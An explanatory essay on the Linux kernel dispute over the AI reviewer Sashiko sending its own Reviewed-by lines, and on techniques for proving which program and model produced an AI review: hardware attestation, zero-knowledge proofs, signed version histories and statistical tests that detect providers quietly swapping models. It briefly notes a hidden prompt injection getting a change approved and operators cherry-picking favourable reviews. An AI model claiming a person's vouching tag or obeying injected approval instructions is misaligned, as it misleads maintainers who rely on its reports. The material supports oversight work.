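On 15 May, Sashiko emailed a Reviewed-by line of its own. The maintainer Krzysztof Kozlowski objected the next morning and started a mailing-list thread, *Stop false review statements* (2026). He based his case on the wording of the documentation:

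- The reviewer says "I state that", but a tool cannot speak as "I" or state anything.
- The tag is a statement of opinion, and a tool has no opinions to state.
- Only a reviewer can offer the tag, and in ordinary English a reviewer is a person.

Kozlowski also estimated that 80–90% of Sashiko's reports were false alarms, but called this a less important reason to object to the tag. On his reading, the tag would be wrong even if the review were excellent.

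Guenter Roeck, who maintains the kernel's hardware monitoring code, had agreed to receive Sashiko's reviews there. He asked where the rules forbade an AI agent from offering the tag. The kernel had a policy on AI contributions, but he knew of none on AI reviews, and he said he would ignore Kozlowski's objection in his own area until there was one. In his experience, 80–90% of the reports were correct. Some identified real bugs in patches that already had Reviewed-by lines from people. After several weeks, he trusted Sashiko's feedback "significantly more than human reviews".

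The two maintainers gave opposite estimates of Sashiko, and neither published a count. Both could be roughly right about the patches they saw. Gushchin had said in March that some subsystems had good prompts and others didn't. Danilo Krummrich found Sashiko's feedback weaker on Rust code than on C code.

They may also have counted different things as false alarms. Exelbierd (2026), in *What's actually in a Sashiko review?*, found that most reviews don't comment on code outside the patch, but those that do often contain several such comments. A maintainer might see a report of an old bug as useful, while the author of an unrelated patch might see it as noise.

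Konstantin Ryabitsev, the kernel.org administrator, argued for reserving the tag for people because it is a "person-trailer" that implies agency, and because people who add themselves to a commit take on a "binding responsibility" for the change. That responsibility has a practical side, since kernel developers' tools often send later messages about a piece of code to everyone who reviewed it. If an address doesn't reach a developer, the sender wastes time and may never get an answer.

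Laurent Pinchart compared Sashiko with inexperienced human reviewers. Such reviewers may give approvals that are worth little at first, but they learn from the replies, so it makes sense to put up with some noise. A bot produces far more reviews and doesn't learn from the replies, although its developers can improve it. Pinchart also opposed forcing authors to act on AI reviews.

Gushchin explained that the line was only meant to tell maintainers that Sashiko had finished and found nothing, so that they didn't have to check the website. He paused the lines while the developers looked for another way to convey this:

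| Proposed form | Who proposed it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A "Scanned-by" line | Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation | Theodore Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 file system, noted that it wouldn't give the result of the scan |
| An "AI-analysed-by" line | Arnaldo Carvalho de Melo | Kozlowski objected that the kernel doesn't record every run of its other checking tools |
| A link to the review or discussion | Ts'o | A reader has to follow the link |
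| A plain sentence in an email, with a link | Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer | The result doesn't become part of the commit's permanent record |

Gushchin accepted Kroah-Hartman's suggestion. Software that collects tags will ignore an ordinary sentence, so the result can reach a maintainer without becoming a formal approval.

### Whether a program can take responsibility

The account of Corbet, who wrote the disputed text, partly supports both sides. Nobody was thinking about automated reviewers at the time, so Roeck was right that the rules didn't address them. But Corbet and the people who agreed to the text had human reviewers in mind, and he thought including bots would be "a stretch".

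Kozlowski's argument from grammar is weak on its own. A program can produce a sentence containing "I", and organisations send automated letters in the first person without confusing anyone. The question is whether anybody vouches for the sentence. Kozlowski first answered it in terms of consciousness, writing in the first draft of his documentation change that making a statement "needs some sort of conscious mind" (quoted in Babka, 2026). Kernel developers have no way to settle whether a language model is conscious. Kozlowski dropped the phrase four days later and argued in the second draft that tools cannot take responsibility for a review.

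That is a better reason because developers can say what responsibility involves. If Leif's patch breaks a driver a year after Asha approved it, someone can ask Asha what she checked. She may remember why a suspicious line looked safe, and she can help fix the driver. If she was careless, other developers will give her next approval less weight, so she has a reason to be careful.

An operator could make Sashiko answer questions too. But the model answering might not be the one that reviewed the patch, and it might have only a log to explain the verdict. A careless review also has no consequences for the program, only for its operator, since maintainers can stop using the service.

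The operator can therefore take responsibility for running the service properly, for example by correcting faulty prompts. But Gushchin couldn't truthfully offer a Reviewed-by line for each patch Sashiko approves, because he hasn't reviewed them. Someone who reads Sashiko's report, examines the patch and agrees with the result can offer one.

Roeck's strongest point still holds, because Sashiko can be more accurate than many human reviewers without being able to take responsibility. A careful maintainer might reasonably prefer its report to a colleague's quick approval. But the Reviewed-by line is a poor way to record that preference, because it combines evidence that the code is sound with the name of a person who has vouched for it.

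### How the rule changed

The version that Kozlowski sent on 20 May, *Clarify that "reviewer" is a person* (2026), added a requirement to the documentation that a reviewer be someone "who has done the work and is a person with known identity". David Hildenbrand, another developer, had suggested the words "with known identity". Kroah-Hartman and Mark Brown gave the patch Reviewed-by lines, and several others supported it. Corbet (2026) applied it on 25 May, nine days after the argument began.

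The rule doesn't define "known identity", and mail programs don't check the condition when someone sends the line, so the rule only stops bots whose operators follow it. Asha could still send a model's approval in her own name without reading the code. That would break the requirement to have done the work, but neither the line nor a signature would reveal it, as with the approvals at Bashi.

### The Assisted-by line

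Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, a patch made with AI help should have a separate Assisted-by line. AI agents must not add a Signed-off-by line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, check its licensing, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it.

Until July 2026, that line was supposed to name the agent and the model version, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *Simplify attribution*, proposed replacing both with "LLM" (large language model), arguing that the names gave companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. Layton (2026), in *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, wanted to drop the line altogether. Layton argued that many people tried to follow the requirement but not everyone did, and that it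 wasn't clear why the project was collecting the information.

Other developers wanted different details. Ts'o pointed out that some people use unreleased models whose names aren't public. He also argued that the program around the model had started to matter, because one such program can work with several models. Pinchart preferred a note on what the model had done, such as "generate some test cases". Chehab (2026) replied to Ts'o that he didn't care which tools produced a patch as long as it passed his review. He added that an author must be able to understand exactly what the patch does.

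By September, the documentation had adopted Brauner's version, which asked for "Assisted-by: LLM", optionally followed by the names of specialised analysis tools. It said that contributions "should" include the line, so Posch's report that the kernel had dropped its AI tag requirement referred either to the requirement to name the model or to a later change.

The Assisted-by line was never a complete record of AI use. When Corbet circulated Brauner's patch, he mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing these lines before accepting patches. DeVault (2026), in *AI in Linux*, counted just over 1,200 commits with the line between September 2025 and late July 2026, which is probably well below the number that involved AI.

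Removing the model's name from a patch does limited harm, because anyone can read the code and a person has signed off on it. Readers have a harder time judging whether to trust an AI's approval, because it may contain nothing to read.

### Torvalds's answer to opponents of AI

In mid-July, Linus Torvalds joined a discussion about linking Sashiko to Patchwork, a system for tracking patches. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that people who object can start their own version of Linux or leave. He called AI a clearly useful tool and said that nobody had to use it, but that he would ignore people who argued against others using it.

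DeVault replied that starting a rival version isn't realistic, because hardly anyone could keep up with a project that large. He also argued that contributors could once avoid AI by not using it to write patches, but were now increasingly expected to respond to Sashiko's comments. Torvalds's statement doesn't settle how much a patch's author has to do about such a comment.

It also did not change the May rule. Torvalds decided that developers may use AI tools, while the documentation specifies who may offer a Reviewed-by line. A project can welcome Sashiko's bug reports without treating its approval as a person's.

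### What the name "Sashiko" refers to

In the May thread, Nikula raised a problem that would remain even if the kernel allowed AI approvals. People earn trust over time through a track record under their names, but the quality of a review from "Sashiko" depends heavily on the model and resources behind it. Nikula thought the service often asked good questions, but stressed that it was "currently" using a particular model and a large number of tokens.

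Ts'o noticed that developers were using the name for two things: the public program and prompts, and the web service that Google runs with them. A second installation of Sashiko, apparently for the networking developers, also uses the name. Several parts determine what a reader gets from a reviewer called Sashiko:

| Part | In Sashiko's case | Who can change it | Can a reader see it in a short approval? |
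|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Sashiko | Anyone running the program | Yes |
| Operator | Google for the main service | Whoever controls the service | Perhaps, from the sender's address |
| Program code | Open source | The developers, or anyone using their own copy | No |
| Prompts | Public, with extra ones for some subsystems | The developers or the operator | No |
| Model version | Gemini 3.1 Pro in spring 2026 | The operator, or the model's vendor | No |
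| Effort | About 3.5 million tokens per patch on average | The operator, through the settings | No, but the website gives the token count |

Which parts make it "the same reviewer" depends on why someone is asking. To complain about a bad review, Asha needs to know who operates the reviewer. To predict how likely the next review is to miss a bug, she needs to know the code, the prompts, the model and the effort, because these affect the error rate. The name has no effect on that rate, which could change a great deal if a new model ran under the old name.

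Gushchin notes that the same model, program and prompts give different results on every run. If each run counted as a separate reviewer, every reviewer would have a record of one review, and nobody could learn anything from it. For judging accuracy, it makes more sense to treat all runs of one configuration as the work of one reviewer, and to start a new record when the configuration changes in a way that might affect accuracy.

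Even then, the record should be kept separately for each type of code. Krummrich's experience with Rust suggests that a configuration can deserve trust on one subsystem and much less on another. The same is true of human reviewers, and maintainers already allow for it when they know the reviewer.

### If the model changes overnight

Suppose Asha's subsystem receives 40 patches a week, and human reviewers miss a bug in 10% of them. Sashiko finds 53% of those bugs, as in Gushchin's test. For simplicity, assume it never raises a false alarm and sends "no problems found" whenever it finds nothing.

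In 25 weeks, Asha receives 1,000 patches, of which 100 contain a hidden bug. Sashiko finds 53 of the bugs and approves the other 947 patches. Of those, 47 are faulty, so the share of approved patches with a hidden bug is:

47 / 947 = 5.0%

One night, the operator switches to a cheaper model that finds only 30% of such bugs. In the next 1,000 patches, Sashiko finds 30 bugs and approves 970 patches, 70 of them faulty:

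70 / 970 = 7.2%

Each approval now carries almost half again as much risk, but the name, address and wording are the same. In the first month, Asha receives about five bug reports instead of eight or nine, a difference that could easily be chance. The bugs the new model missed may take months to appear.

Asha's earlier record is therefore poor evidence of how accurate the new approvals are. It still has some value, because the program and prompts also affect the result and they stayed the same. The switch doesn't reduce the value of the old approvals either. But if each approval names only "Sashiko", an auditor who later learns of the switch has to find an approval's date to tell whether it came before or after.

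A change can also improve a reviewer. Sashiko went from finding about 30% of the test bugs to finding 53% in a couple of months, so a maintainer who had dismissed the early version would have underrated the one Gushchin announced.

The quality of a human reviewer's work can also change if the reviewer is tired, loses interest or starts leaving the work to a model. Maintainers can't see this in a Reviewed-by line either. But a person usually changes gradually and has a reputation to protect, while an operator can replace the whole basis of Sashiko's judgement between two patches.

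Google could preserve some trust in Sashiko when it switches models by running each new model on a fixed set of kernel bugs, publishing the result with the date of the switch, and including the model version in every review. A laboratory can similarly keep its reputation when it buys a new instrument if it checks the instrument against known samples before using it. Asha's trust would rest partly on Google's habit of testing, but she would still be taking Google's word for the model version unless hardware or outside tests could confirm it.

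### Judging the review by its content

Some developers would say that none of this matters because a review should stand on its content. When others in the May thread complained about Google's closed model, Kroah-Hartman wrote that "the model doesn't matter" and that developers just wanted the results.

This is a good answer when a review reports a bug. Ts'o described a report that the kernel's readahead code, which loads data before a program asks for it, could behave differently depending on timing. The ext4 developers could decide that the problem didn't matter, because readahead is only a hint. They didn't need to know which model had found it or whether that model's previous reports were right, though a history of false alarms would still affect whether they bothered to read the report.

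It fails for an approval that says only "looks good", which makes no claim about a particular line for Asha to check. She can test the approval only by reviewing the patch herself, which is the work she hoped to avoid. Nikula likewise said that negative feedback is easier to deal with, because a bare approval doesn't show how rigorous the review was. The approval's value depends entirely on how often that reviewer misses bugs, and a change of model can alter that rate.

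Kozlowski cited a case where Sashiko had offered a Reviewed-by line for a one-line patch that the maintainer still found unsatisfactory. He linked to a message from Roeck's own mail domain, so the maintainer was probably Roeck, who had defended the tool. One case is weak evidence about Sashiko's accuracy, and Kozlowski acknowledged that people approve faulty patches too. But a maintainer who reads only the approval cannot tell an approval like this from a sound one.

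Kroah-Hartman had drawn a related distinction when Gushchin pointed out that tools had used Reported-by lines for years. A Reported-by line credits a tool with finding a problem, and the problem exists whatever anyone thinks of the tool.

When an AI reviewer approves a patch, it could list the functions it examined, the ways it thought the patch could fail and why it ruled each one out, instead of just reporting "no problems found". Asha could check two or three of those reasons, and if one was wrong, she would know not to rely on the rest. As with a hop in an HDP token, the list would be stronger evidence if a separate program recorded which files the model opened. Even an accurate list can't show that the model considered everything it should have, so Asha would still have to rely on the record of that configuration for bugs the model didn't think of.

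## Proving with hardware which program and model ran

Asha has to trust Google about which model Sashiko used to review a patch. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of cryptography and AI, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, that people quite often suspect an organisation of running a different program from the one it claims to run. Remote attestation can replace some of Asha's trust in Google with a report signed by the machine's hardware.

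### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation for AI usually relies on a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer, designed so that the machine's owner and its ordinary operating system can't read or change what is in its memory. Suppose Asha's company runs an AI reviewer in one, and Nadia wants to know what is running there:

1. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece, and so on. The hardware combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement.
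2. Nadia sends a challenge, a random number that she has never used before.
3. The hardware writes a report containing the measurement, the challenge and the version of its own built-in software (its firmware). It signs the report with a private key that is meant never to leave the chip.
4. Nadia checks the signature and the challenge. She then compares the measurement with an approved value that she got from a source she trusts.

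The measurement starts at M₀ = 0. Each component then updates it:

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁, H(componentᵢ))

Here H is the hash function. A malicious component could record a false hash for the software that loads after it, but its own hash enters the measurement before it runs, and nothing that loads later can remove it.

The challenge shows that the report is new. Without it, the company could run the approved program once, save the report, switch to another program and keep sending Nadia the old report.

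### Why the verifier has to trust the chip's maker

Nadia also needs evidence that the report's signing key belongs to a real chip. The maker provides this by giving each chip a secret during manufacture and issuing a certificate for the chip's signing key. A chain of certificates connects that key to the maker's root key, and Nadia's software has a copy of the root public key.

If the maker, or a thief with the root private key, certified a key that isn't in any chip, the key's holder could sign a report with any measurement they liked, and it would pass all of Nadia's checks. She also has to trust the maker's design, because a chip with faulty firmware can sign a false measurement with a genuine key. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to attestation because it moves the trust to the maker's root keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from effects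 such as timing.

An AI server often needs two such reports because the main processor runs the reviewing program, while a graphics processor (GPU) does most of the model's calculations. The GPU often comes from another company, and if so, Nadia has to trust both companies. She also needs evidence that the two chips are working together over a protected connection.

### An attested code review

Suppose Asha's company uses an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, and Leif opens a pull request. The hardware measures the reviewing program, giving P. The program itself hashes four other things:

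- **W:** the model's weights
- **I:** the instructions, including the system prompt, the list of tools and the settings
- **C:** the commit's ID and the hash of its files
- **R:** the finished review, including the verdict

The hardware's report has a small field that the program can fill with data of its choice. Once the review is finished, the program combines the four hashes with Nadia's challenge, N, and puts the result in that field:

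D = H(N, W, I, C, R)

The hardware signs P and D together. Nadia receives the signed report, the review and the values behind D, and makes these checks:

| Nadia's check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead to the maker's root key | Ordinary software posing as a protected chip |
| P matches the approved program | A short script that writes "approve" without calling the model |
| D matches the values she received | A change to any of those values after the hardware signed |
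| N is the challenge she sent | An old report |
| W matches the published weights | A cheaper or retrained model under the same name |
| I matches the approved instructions | A new instruction to approve anything that compiles |
| C matches the commit the project wants to merge | A genuine review of different code |
| R matches the review she received | An edited verdict or a deleted warning |

The hardware confirms only P and that this program supplied D. The other checks depend on what the approved program does. W is good evidence if the program hashes the weights as it loads them into the model, but if it copies W from a settings file, the company can enter any hash it likes. So somebody has to read the program's source code before approving P.

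Hashing a very large model as one long file can be impractical. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, proposes hashing each layer separately and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree, the structure Sigstore's Rekor uses for its log.

The company could still cheat by choosing among genuine reviews. A model can give different answers to the same question, so the company could run the review twenty times and send Nadia the one that approved the change. Every check in the table would pass. The program can prevent this by deriving its random choices from the challenge, provided its calculations are exactly repeatable, or by numbering its runs and reporting all of them.

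Nadia may also be auditing a review from last year, when she wasn't there to send a challenge. The project's server can send one when Leif opens the pull request and put the report in a transparency log. Nadia then relies on the log for the report's date.

The hardware doesn't have to sign every review. In Sharif's draft, a signed record made at deployment ties an ordinary signing key to the model's weight hash and to a hardware report, and that key then signs each answer. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs sketched another arrangement, described in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, in which a key server releases keys only to a machine whose measurement matches the expected value. If a project stored its AI reviewer's signing key on such a server, a valid signature would imply that an approved program had obtained the key, but only if that program kept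 the key out of the agent's reach.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation on a large scale since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple said at launch that each server measures its operating system and other executable code. Apple publishes the measurements of every production release in a transparency log, and also publishes the software images so that researchers can inspect a release and confirm that it matches its log entry.

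The user's device makes the comparison automatically and encrypts each request so that only servers with a measurement in the log can read it. Apple therefore can't send one person's request to a server with special software without listing that software publicly or defeating its own hardware. The possibility that Apple could defeat the hardware matters more here than elsewhere, because Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers.

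Apple built the system to protect users' privacy, so the device runs its check before sending anything. The check doesn't give the user a receipt, like the signed report in Nadia's example, that an auditor could later use to confirm which model wrote a particular answer.

Publishing the measurements makes outside checks possible. noze quotes a description of another system, which compares its machines' reports with "internal reference values", so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. noze also finds that the best evidence a company can usually show an auditor today is a log, and that Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't log calls to models unless the customer turns logging on.

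### Making the program the identity

Zero-knowledge proofs, which the First Person Project proposed for kernel developers, can also show which program ran, without special hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the program without revealing it, then runs the program and computes a proof that the committed program produced a particular output. Anyone can check the proof much faster than they could rerun the program.

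Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, use such proofs to make an agent's program part of its identity, so that someone with a stolen key can't run different code in the agent's name. Their system, BAID, works as follows:

1. The owner registers the agent on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The agent's identifier covers a hash of the program, a hash of its configuration and the owner's ID.
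2. At the start of a session, the agent proves that a face captured by the camera is similar enough to the owner's stored face data.
3. It proves that its configuration matches the registered hash.
4. At each step of the task, it proves that the registered program handled the step correctly and that the previous step's proof was valid. Nobody can then remove or reorder steps in the middle.

Lin and colleagues tested a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip. Running the program took less than 20 milliseconds at each stage, but proving it took 15 seconds for the face check, 31 for the configuration and about 39 for each step of the task. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. At that rate, proving a 30-step review of a change would take about 20 minutes.

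These times don't include the language model. BAID's agent calls a model on another company's server, and the proof shows only that the answer came over a secure connection from, say, OpenAI, which could have used any model to write it. The proof therefore covers the code around the model, but the model that judges Leif's change still has to be trusted.

The face check may also prove less than it seems to. Lin and colleagues require a list of numbers from the camera to be similar to one in the agent's configuration. A program that could read the configuration might submit the stored list as if it came from the camera.

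### What it costs to prove a large model's answer

Proving the model's own calculation is much more expensive, but it has recently become feasible for large models. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a system called FlashProve on 2 November. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented another the same month and compared the two:

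| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, with about 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, with about 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 111 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second |
| Size of the proof | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB (about 141 MB) |
| What it checks by default | One token, the model's most likely next one | The whole answer, including random choices and where it stops |
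| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No |

According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary server takes to process the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long, and Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

That is cheap for a short answer but expensive for a thorough code review. Sashiko used an average of 3.5 million tokens per patch. Even with Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model, proving that many tokens at Sable's speed and price would take one GPU about 22 hours and cost about $55. A project could limit the cost by asking for a proof only when somebody disputes a review, as long as the operator has saved the inputs.

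An optional FlashProve policy checks every token of an answer against a looser standard, but it accepts an answer that somebody has cut short. A review could therefore pass even if it had lost its last paragraph, which contained the only warning. Sable would detect the cut, but its proofs reveal a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

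FlashProve and Sable also prove a modified model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models use floating-point numbers, and rounding can differ between machines. The modified model's most likely next token differs from the original's at 7–9% of positions for FlashProve and 14% for Sable. Song objects that an honest provider running the original model sometimes won't be able to prove its answer. An operator can avoid this by using the whole-number version for its reviews, and the loss of quality may be small. On two standard tests, Solberg's whole-number versions of two related models scored within two points of the originals.

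Song's alternative leaves the original model running and proves that a random sample of its calculations is correct, within limits for rounding. The default settings catch a provider that uses a cheaper model for the whole answer, but they would pass one that skipped just under half of the work.

Even a complete proof of the model's calculation covers only part of an agent's review. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that earlier systems prove only a single inference, so a dishonest provider could invent the results of the agent's tools. The agent might then reason correctly from an invented test report and conclude that Leif's change is safe. A full proof would have to combine a proof like BAID's, which covers the program and its tools, with one like FlashProve's or Sable's, which covers the model. Hardware attestation can cover both with a small fraction of the computation, so anyone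 willing to trust the hardware's maker will find it more practical for routine reviews.

### Checking a configuration without hardware

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated eight organisations whose agents send one another requests, to test how much it helps to compare an agent's configuration with approved values. Before an agent acts, ATI compares the agent's model, one of its tools and the hash of its system prompt with the values on record.

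In one attack, someone replaced the agent's model with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The agent's key and certificate stayed the same, so the identity checks passed every time, and nothing in the new model's work revealed the replacement. Comparing models stopped all 75 attempts. Comparing prompts raised the share of prompt replacements stopped from 27% to 100%.

These results show that a configuration check catches substitutions that a key check misses, but not that it can catch a dishonest operator. ATI's checks are simple comparisons inside the simulation, and no hardware signs a report. Nguyen and Husain's released software does use signed reports, but the agent's own host generates them, so whoever controls the host can report the approved model while running another. ATI also recognises the tool by its name and location in the code, so an altered tool under the same name might pass.

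### What a matching measurement leaves open

Nadia may not know what the program behind an approved hash does. If the company keeps its program secret, a matching measurement shows only that the program hasn't changed, and the program might have ignored half of each file from the start. She can trust it more if the source is public and anyone who builds it gets the same hash, or if an independent expert has inspected it.

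A hash of secret weights is similarly useful. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants saw proof of the model version as practical and commercially useful, because it would let an auditor check whether the running model is the one that outside testers evaluated. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, doesn't guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

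Attestation doesn't prevent prompt injection. If a hidden instruction gets Leif's change approved, the hardware will correctly report that the approved program, weights and instructions produced the approval. This kind of attack failed about half the time with or without ATI's comparisons. The program could include in D a hash of everything the model read, which would help Nadia investigate afterwards but wouldn't protect the review.

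Researchers have also published physical attacks on protected hardware, and some of these attacks expose the keys that sign reports. Someone with such a key can sign any measurement until the maker learns of the theft and revokes the chip's certificate. According to noze, NVIDIA's description of the protection on its H100 GPUs excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". This gap is serious when the operator is the suspect, because the operator usually has access to the machine. Attestation is stronger evidence when an independent data centre with no stake in the review holds the hardware.

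### A signed history of versions

Every update changes the hashes. If the company corrects a typo in the system prompt, the value I changes and Nadia's check fails until she gets a new approved value. If the hashes were the reviewer's whole identity, each correction would create a new reviewer. The company needs a lasting name for the reviewer and a signed history showing which version that name referred to at any time.

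For a reviewer called "agent:reviewer", the record for version n could be:

Vₙ = (name, n, H(Vₙ₋₁), P, W, I, start date, test results, next signing key)

Each record contains the hash of the one before, as in gittuf's log. The last field names the key that must sign the next record, so the company can replace its key without losing the history. Several parties could sign, each for something they are in a position to know:

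| Who signs | What the signature means |
|---|---|
| The company running the reviewer | It presents this as the next version of the same reviewer |
| The model's developer | Weights with hash W are the release it published under this name |
| An independent tester | This combination of program, weights and instructions achieved these results |
| Two people from the project | The project accepts this version's reviews from the start date |

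The company's signature links a new version to the reviewer's earlier history, but it shouldn't be enough to make the new version's approvals count. Otherwise, one person at the company could replace a careful reviewer with one that approves everything. Requiring two people from the project to accept each new version would help meet SLSA's condition that nobody can change a trusted robot alone. A project that uses gittuf could store the accepted hashes in its signed policy.

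To check an old review, Nadia finds the record that matches its P, W and I, checks the record's signatures and follows the links back to the first version. She also confirms that the review's date falls between the start of this version and the start of the next. The records should be kept in a transparency log, because a company could otherwise show different histories to different people or leave out the newest version.

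The proposals already include parts of this. BAID lets an owner update an agent's entry on the blockchain and records the time and version. Only the owner has to authorise the update, so the entry can link two unrelated programs. Sharif's draft links the training data, the weights, the deployment and each answer. It can also link a model to a compressed copy, which has a different hash, and record how much the compression changed each layer.

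But those links all stay within one version of a model, and the draft's record for the weights has no field for the previous version. The draft also suits immediate checks better than later audits. It recommends accepting an answer's timestamp only within 300 seconds and removing a replaced key from the public list after 30 days. The provider still keeps the key in an archive. A project that wants to check reviews years later should save the keys and version records with its code.

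Asha can see from the history when the model changed and who accepted the change. How much of her trust in the old version should carry over to the new one depends on the test results in the record. Kernel developers raised the same question about Sashiko.

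## Testing from outside which model answers

Hardware reports and signed version histories both require cooperation from the company running the AI reviewer. If it offers neither, Asha can still send the service questions and compare the answers with those of the model the company claims to use. Researchers have developed such tests mostly to check companies that sell access to language models over the internet. These companies have a reason to substitute a smaller or compressed model, because it costs less to run and customers see only the text.

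### Model equality testing

A language model's answers vary because it normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates. Turning the randomness off doesn't make answers from different machines match. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services with the randomness off and never got exactly the answer their own copy of the model gave.

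Asha therefore has to compare whole sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical problem, the two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

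MMD = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If the models are the same, two answers from different sets are about as similar as two answers from the same set, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero.

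Suppose Asha asks for a one-word name for the bug in a function, ten times each. The trusted copy answers "leak" nine times and "race" once, while the service answers "leak" three times and "race" seven times. Two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't:

- Within the trusted set, 36 of the 45 pairs match, or 0.80.
- Within the service's set, 24 of the 45 pairs match, or 0.53.
- Between the sets, 34 of the 100 pairs match, or 0.34.

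MMD = 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65

To find out whether 0.65 is unusually large, Asha repeatedly deals the 20 answers at random into two groups of ten. About 2% of the possible deals give a value at least as large, so the p-value is about 2%. If she has set her limit at 5%, she concludes that the service differs from the trusted copy.

With that limit, an honest service fails about one test in 20, which is the false alarm rate. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a service that differs. A stricter limit lowers both, while more answers raise the power.

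Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. It had a median power (chance of detection) of 77.4% against changes such as compression, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits. It detected almost every swap between different models, but only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models, and the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's services failed every test. These failures don't prove that anyone swapped a model, since compression or a wrongly implemented setting can have the same effect. Gao's coauthor Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this, and say that they didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

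### Resellers that misstate their model

The strongest evidence of false model names concerns resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting how they obtain it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers.

The team tested eight models from each of three resellers with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool. LLMmap sends a set of questions and looks for the known model whose answers are closest to the ones it receives. For 11 of the 24 services, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two of the resellers sold a model as GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

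The team measured the tools' error rates on six services they set up with known models. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. For Gao and colleagues' test, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. If LLMmap is as accurate on real services, 24 honest ones would produce about one failure, so its errors can't explain the 11 failures. But a failure doesn't always mean a cheaper model, since what two resellers sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

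A service can also pass a fingerprint test and still give much worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, yet its score on a set of medical exam questions fell from 84% on Google's own service to about 37%. The paper suggests that the resellers ran the real model but limited how much it could reason. An AI reviewer's operator could save money the same way without changing the model's name or weights.

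### Substituting on some requests only

A provider is harder to catch if it sends only some requests to the cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues had a compressed model answer 20% of requests, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would flag a service using only the advertised model. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the advertised model. Asking a model for its name doesn't reliably identify it, because a system prompt can make it give a different name.

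Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for these mixtures. It needs only the returned text, but the tester must have the claimed model's weights:

1. The tester's copy of the model calculates how surprising each reply is, compared with text the model would write itself. The result is a score in standard deviations.
2. Honest providers use different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choices are), which moves all the scores together. The test finds the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero.
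3. It counts the replies that still score above 3. If there are more than honest configurations normally produce, it flags the service.

The team tried this on services that claimed to run the model Qwen3.8-27B, with replies of up to 400 tokens. The table shows how often the test caught a provider that used another model for 10% of requests:

| Model behind 10% of replies | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
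|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, run by an outside provider | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same model, so the difference presumably comes from how each company configured it. Sending more requests doesn't help if the settings hide the substitute.

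Across 26 honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In trials with short replies, Gao and colleagues' test caught none of the 10% mixtures at 200 requests after the team adjusted it to tolerate the same honest settings. The rank-based uniformity test that *DiFR* (2025) describes also caught none of them. It ranks each reply among about 100 replies to the same prompt from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

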